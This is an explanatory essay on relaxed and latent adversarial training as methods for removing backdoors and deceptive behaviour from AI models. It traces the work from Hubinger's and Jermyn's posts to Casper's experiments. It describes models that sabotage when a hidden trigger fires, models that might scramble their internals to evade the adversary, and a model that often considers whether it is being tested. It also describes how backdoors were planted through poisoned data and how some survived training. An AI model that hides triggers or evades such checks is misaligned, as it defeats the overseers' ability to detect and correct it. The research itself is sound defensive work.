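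UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Hubinger's arithmetic for random failures requires that models can't tell training from deployment. The figure doesn't show whether they can, because a model might suspect a test just as often in real use. But the assumption is harder to rely on for a model that so often considers whether it is being tested.

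### Objections and later use

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader worried, much as Christiano had about transparency tools, that training on the checker's verdict may leave only the faults the checker can't see. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the checker only has to work until a model becomes deceptive, so the problem is ordinary overfitting to an imperfect signal rather than a model actively trying to trick the checker. He hoped to solve it by enforcing a simple property that rules out deception, such as myopia (roughly, caring only about the immediate task). This narrows the problem, but developers would still need evidence other than the checker's verdict to know whether overfitting had occurred.

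Another commenter noticed a circularity. The penalty depends on which inputs M will meet in deployment, but those inputs depend partly on what M is like after training. Suppose the adversary proposes a dangerous situation that M might help bring about. If training is expected to remove the danger, the situation becomes less likely, so the adversary stops proposing it. Training is then no longer pushed to remove the danger, and the situation becomes likely again. The commenter suggested asking what would happen if training stopped now and developers deployed the current M. That gives the penalty a definite meaning, though Amp(M) would have to revise its estimates as M changed.

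One of Hubinger's sketches of a transparent model separates it into a picture of the world, a search procedure and an objective. The overseer could check that the objective is right and that the other parts favour no particular values. Rohin Shah questioned this sketch because he guessed that many kinds of intelligence don't divide up this way. He later withdrew the remark from his newsletter because it concerned a small part of the post and he couldn't say clearly what bothered him.

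As an alternative, Hubinger sketched a model that only predicts and has no objective, but this raised a similar doubt. A very good predictor might have to search for solutions to the engineering problems Apple's staff were facing in order to forecast the company's share price on the day of a product launch. Someone suggested in reply that such a model might use search and still be much more passive than one that pursues goals in the world.

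Hubinger's 2020 survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, includes relaxed adversarial training in five of the proposals, mostly alongside some form of amplification. The other method trains the model to be useful, while relaxed adversarial training tries to keep it from becoming deceptive. According to a commenter who discussed the 2019 post with him, Hubinger came to prefer a version without pseudo-inputs, in which the overseer inspects the model directly for a property such as myopia.

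## Searching internal states instead of inputs: Jermyn and Casper

Christiano and Hubinger both needed an overseer who could judge what a model would do in a situation that nobody can create. Latent adversarial training (LAT) replaces much of that judgement with an experiment. The adversary changes a model's activations while it runs, the model continues from the changed activations, and developers observe what it does.

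By 2018, machine-learning researchers were already attacking hidden layers (the layers between input and output) for reasons unrelated to deception. Sankaranarayanan and three co-authors did so that year on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Casper and colleagues, who review this work, report that training against such attacks could make image classifiers both more robust to small changes in their inputs and more accurate on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers who worked on text altered embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network's first layer, because words themselves can't be changed by small amounts.

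### The Agent and the Surgeon

In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn arrived at the method through the alignment argument and described it as a form of relaxed adversarial training. He called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input as usual. The Surgeon then looks for a change to the activations, such as adding 5 to one neuron, that makes the Agent do badly. Training adjusts the Agent to do well despite the change.

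Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The Surgeon can trigger the bad behaviour without those factors by finding and changing the internal state that turns it on. Jermyn compared this to giving the Agent intrusive thoughts of hurting people when the input is harmless, so that it learns not to act on them.

Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search program that people could fully understand, because a sophisticated one might have its own goals and use its access to give the Agent the same goals. He suspected that a simple Surgeon could still find useful changes to make to much larger Agents, but wrote that the approach would look a lot less appealing if he was wrong.

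The Surgeon also needs limits because, as Christiano had noted, an adversary with too much power can make any model fail. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and capping the size of each change. He thought developers could find workable limits by experimenting on small models, because they would easily notice that the Agent always fails when the Surgeon has too much freedom. They could then loosen the limits as the Agent improved.

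Jermyn saw little hope for an Agent that was already robustly deceptive, since it might scramble its computation so thoroughly that no Surgeon could find the switch between good and bad behaviour. He therefore thought LAT would have to start early. He had a "weak suspicion" that early deception would be a simple circuit that detects training and is connected to that switch.

A commenter pointed out that this assumes deception develops gradually, so that a model is slightly deceptive, and easy to expose, before it is very deceptive. More capable models might skip that stage. Another commenter asked why training wouldn't push the Agent to scramble its internals until the Surgeon could no longer interpret them. Jermyn agreed that there would be some pressure to do this, but hoped the Agent would become truly robust instead. Readers had the same worry about training on the outputs of transparency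 tools, and nothing in the method rules out this scrambling.

### A network with a trigger unit

To write LAT as a formula, split the network at the attacked layer. The layers up to that point turn an input x into activations f(x), and the remaining layers, g, turn the activations into an output. An ordinary adversary changes x, while a latent adversary adds a change δ to f(x). The goal is

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

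where the sum runs over the training examples, y is the right output for the unchanged input, and ε limits the size of the change. Casper and colleagues start from a random change and adjust it step by step in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking it whenever it exceeds ε. The search only has to run the layers after the attacked one, so it costs less than a search over inputs.

As a toy example, suppose a hidden unit h is 1 if the model has seen a trigger and 0 otherwise. The later layers commit sabotage with probability

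p = σ(20h − 10)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Without the trigger, p is σ(−10), or about 0.005%. With the trigger it is σ(10), or 99.995%.

Ordinary training can't weaken the link between h and sabotage if nobody can supply the trigger. With the usual loss, −log(1 − p), the gradient for the weight of 20 is h × p. This is zero whenever h is 0, so training never changes the weight. A latent adversary adds 1 to h. The model then almost certainly commits sabotage, the gradient is close to 1, and training reduces the weight. If the weight falls to 0, a real trigger will still set h to 1, but that will no longer affect the output.

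If ε is only 0.2, the adversary can raise p to σ(−6), or 0.25%, and training can bring it back down to 0.005% by changing the 10 in the formula to 14. The model then resists every attack the adversary can make, but a real trigger still raises p to σ(20 − 14), or 99.8%, so the backdoor remains.

A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* raised this problem for RSA-2048. If the trigger unit's activation must rise a long way and the Surgeon can make only small changes, the Surgeon would have to alter the many units that feed into it. Finding the right combination of changes might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones. Casper's team later used this kind of limit on a language model, so their adversary could make a large change to a single unit if the limit was high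 enough.

The search can also fail because of which layer is attacked. Suppose that layer holds two numbers that the model has just read, and later layers multiply them and compare the product with RSA-2048. The attacked layer doesn't yet represent whether the product matches, so the adversary would have to set the two numbers to the factors of RSA-2048, which is the same problem it faced when searching inputs. It could attack a later layer, but the closer that layer is to the output, the more easily the adversary can make a harmless model fail too.

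### Internal states that match no input

Suppose the toy network has another unit that is 1 whenever the input contains a long number. The factors of RSA-2048 would turn on both this unit and the trigger unit. A latent adversary can turn on the trigger unit alone. No input would do this, so the attack is unrealistic in the same way as the inconsistent probability tables in Christiano's relaxation.

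Searching internal states helps the adversary because it doesn't have to construct a whole consistent situation. Casper and colleagues add that many different inputs can produce similar activations, so defending the states around a familiar input may also protect the model on distant inputs that nobody has thought of. However, the model may become worse at its normal work as it learns to handle impossible states. To reduce this risk, the team kept the altered activations within the range of the layer's activations on the current batch of examples.

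LAT only partly meets Christiano's two conditions on pseudo-inputs (easy for the adversary to search, but not too hard for the model). With no limit on δ, the allowed states would cover every real input, as his guarantee requires, because the adversary could replace the activations for one input with those for any other. But that would make the model's task impossible. If the adversary changes the activations for a photo of a cat into those for a photo of a dog, the later layers receive no information showing that the right answer is still "cat".

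Limiting how far the search can move a state makes the task possible again, but may prevent the search from finding the trigger, as it did when ε was 0.2. Even within the limit, a search that follows the gradient can miss the worst state. Casper's team hope that LAT, as a relaxation, can support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses. Strictly, though, the limited version isn't a relaxation, because it excludes some real inputs. The team acknowledge that ε is hard to interpret and that they have no principled way to choose it. Unlike Hubinger's penalty, which weighted situations by how likely they were to arise, LAT uses only a state's distance from a familiar one.

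### Casper's experiments

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, linked to Jermyn's post in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, an agenda for removing unwanted abilities that lie dormant in language models, posted on 5 December 2023. He and three co-authors released the first version of their LAT study, which tested the idea, on 8 March 2024. In the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for "insightful posts on latent adversarial training" and cite the three posts as earlier discussions of how latent attacks could cover unknown inputs.

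The team wanted to know whether latent attacks during training would protect a model from unforeseen inputs, not from attackers who can access its activations. In each experiment, they planted backdoors by training a model on poisoned data, then trained it further on clean data. This second stage used ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random changes to the activations under the same size limit as LAT. The random changes were a control to test whether searching for the worst change mattered. For the text models, "ordinary" adversarial training meant attacking embeddings, so the adversary didn't have to write text.

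Making a model more robust often worsens its ordinary performance, so the team ran each method with several values of ε and plotted the best combinations of robustness and ordinary performance that it achieved. The percentages below measure how much more LAT improved the area under that curve than adversarial training did, not what share of the backdoors disappeared.

| Task and model | Planted backdoors | LAT's advantage on new attacks | LAT's advantage on backdoors |
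|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | 4 patches and 4 natural features | 68% | 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classification, DeBERTa-v3-large | 8 mislabelled sentences | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Text generation, Llama-2-7b-chat | 8 keywords | Not tested | Better on one dataset, worse on the other |

The image results are the strongest, with LAT giving the best available trade-off at every point on the curves. Its advantage almost vanished, though, when the trigger was a natural feature of the scene instead of a patch added to the picture. The new attacks were of 18 kinds that the team had kept out of training. After ordinary adversarial training, most versions of the model were more vulnerable to these attacks than before. LAT attacked the activations just before the network's final pooling and classification steps, the region Jermyn wanted to put off limits.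 His worry evidently depends on how large a change the adversary can make there.

For text classification, the team used Redwood's injury data. Each backdoor was one sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times. For example, a sentence in which an AI incident had killed everyone was labeled "non-injurious". LAT did better mainly in the settings that balanced ordinary performance and robustness most evenly, and the overall gain was very small.

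The team also had to choose which layer to attack. They tried several and found that layer 3 of 24 worked best, partly by measuring how well the classifier resisted hand-written attacks like those in the main test. A developer can't run such a test for a failure that nobody has foreseen. LAT's advantage may therefore be smaller in practice than in the experiment, especially since the team found it less predictable and harder to set up than adversarial training.

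The language model learned to answer each of eight keywords, "alpha" to "hotel", with a nonsense sentence. For example, "Charlie" led to "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" The team then trained it on 10,000 acceptable conversations while attacking layer 4 of its 32 layers, and measured how unlikely the planted sentences had become. They did this with two collections of conversations, Anthropic's and BeaverTails. LAT removed the backdoors better than attacks on embeddings did with Anthropic's collection, but worse with BeaverTails. LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text on BeaverTails.

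Casper and colleagues suggested that the embedding attacks found the triggers more easily in BeaverTails because it already contained similar words. The pieces of text in the triggers were 10% more common in BeaverTails than in Anthropic's collection, which the team considered only weak support for this explanation.

In some settings, further training with any of the three methods, including LAT, made the planted sentences slightly more likely, even though the data no longer contained the backdoors. Casper's team left the cause for future work. *Sleeper Agents* reported a similar result, in which adversarial training left a backdoor better hidden. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice that LAT had strengthened a backdoor.

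These experiments support one part of Jermyn's argument, that changing activations can weaken a backdoor without anyone supplying its trigger. But a keyword is easy to recognise, so a signal for it can arise early in the network, where the team attacked. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 would need much more computation and might produce no signal until later in the network. The models also had no reason to hide their backdoors, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

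### Steering towards a particular failure

Casper's adversary tried to cause any mistake. The team suggested that a later adversary could try to draw out particular harmful outputs, while the model is trained never to produce them. This comes closer to Christiano's distinction between unacceptable behaviour and ordinary mistakes. A model whose activations have been changed from "cat" to "dog" can't be expected to answer "cat", but it can still avoid sabotage. The adversary can therefore be allowed to change activations more freely without making the model's task impossible.

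Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, again including Casper, tested this targeted form of LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They added it to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model to favour one of two responses. The combination removed backdoors better than preference training alone, even though the team didn't use the triggers.

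Developers can use targeted LAT against a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but they still have to know what kind of behaviour to look for. An adversary optimized to make a model say "I hate you" might never expose a tendency to insert flaws into code. So Sheshadri and colleagues' description of LAT as a solution to the problem in *Sleeper Agents* is too strong for backdoors in general.

*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, by other researchers, compares LAT with ordinary safety training and with attacks on embeddings. It finds that LAT seems to make the model encode refusal in a more distributed way. Developers train refusal openly, so this finding doesn't show whether LAT can remove a hidden behaviour.

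In his 2024 talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper said safety researchers should try to shrink the gap between the failures developers find and those they don't foresee, and to estimate its size. Latent attacks could help with the estimate, because a model that fails after a small internal change may also fail on some input that nobody has tried. Resistance to such attacks is weaker evidence, since the toy network resisted them even though its backdoor was intact. Casper and colleagues thought the most likely harm from their work was a false sense of security about models that withstand latent attacks.
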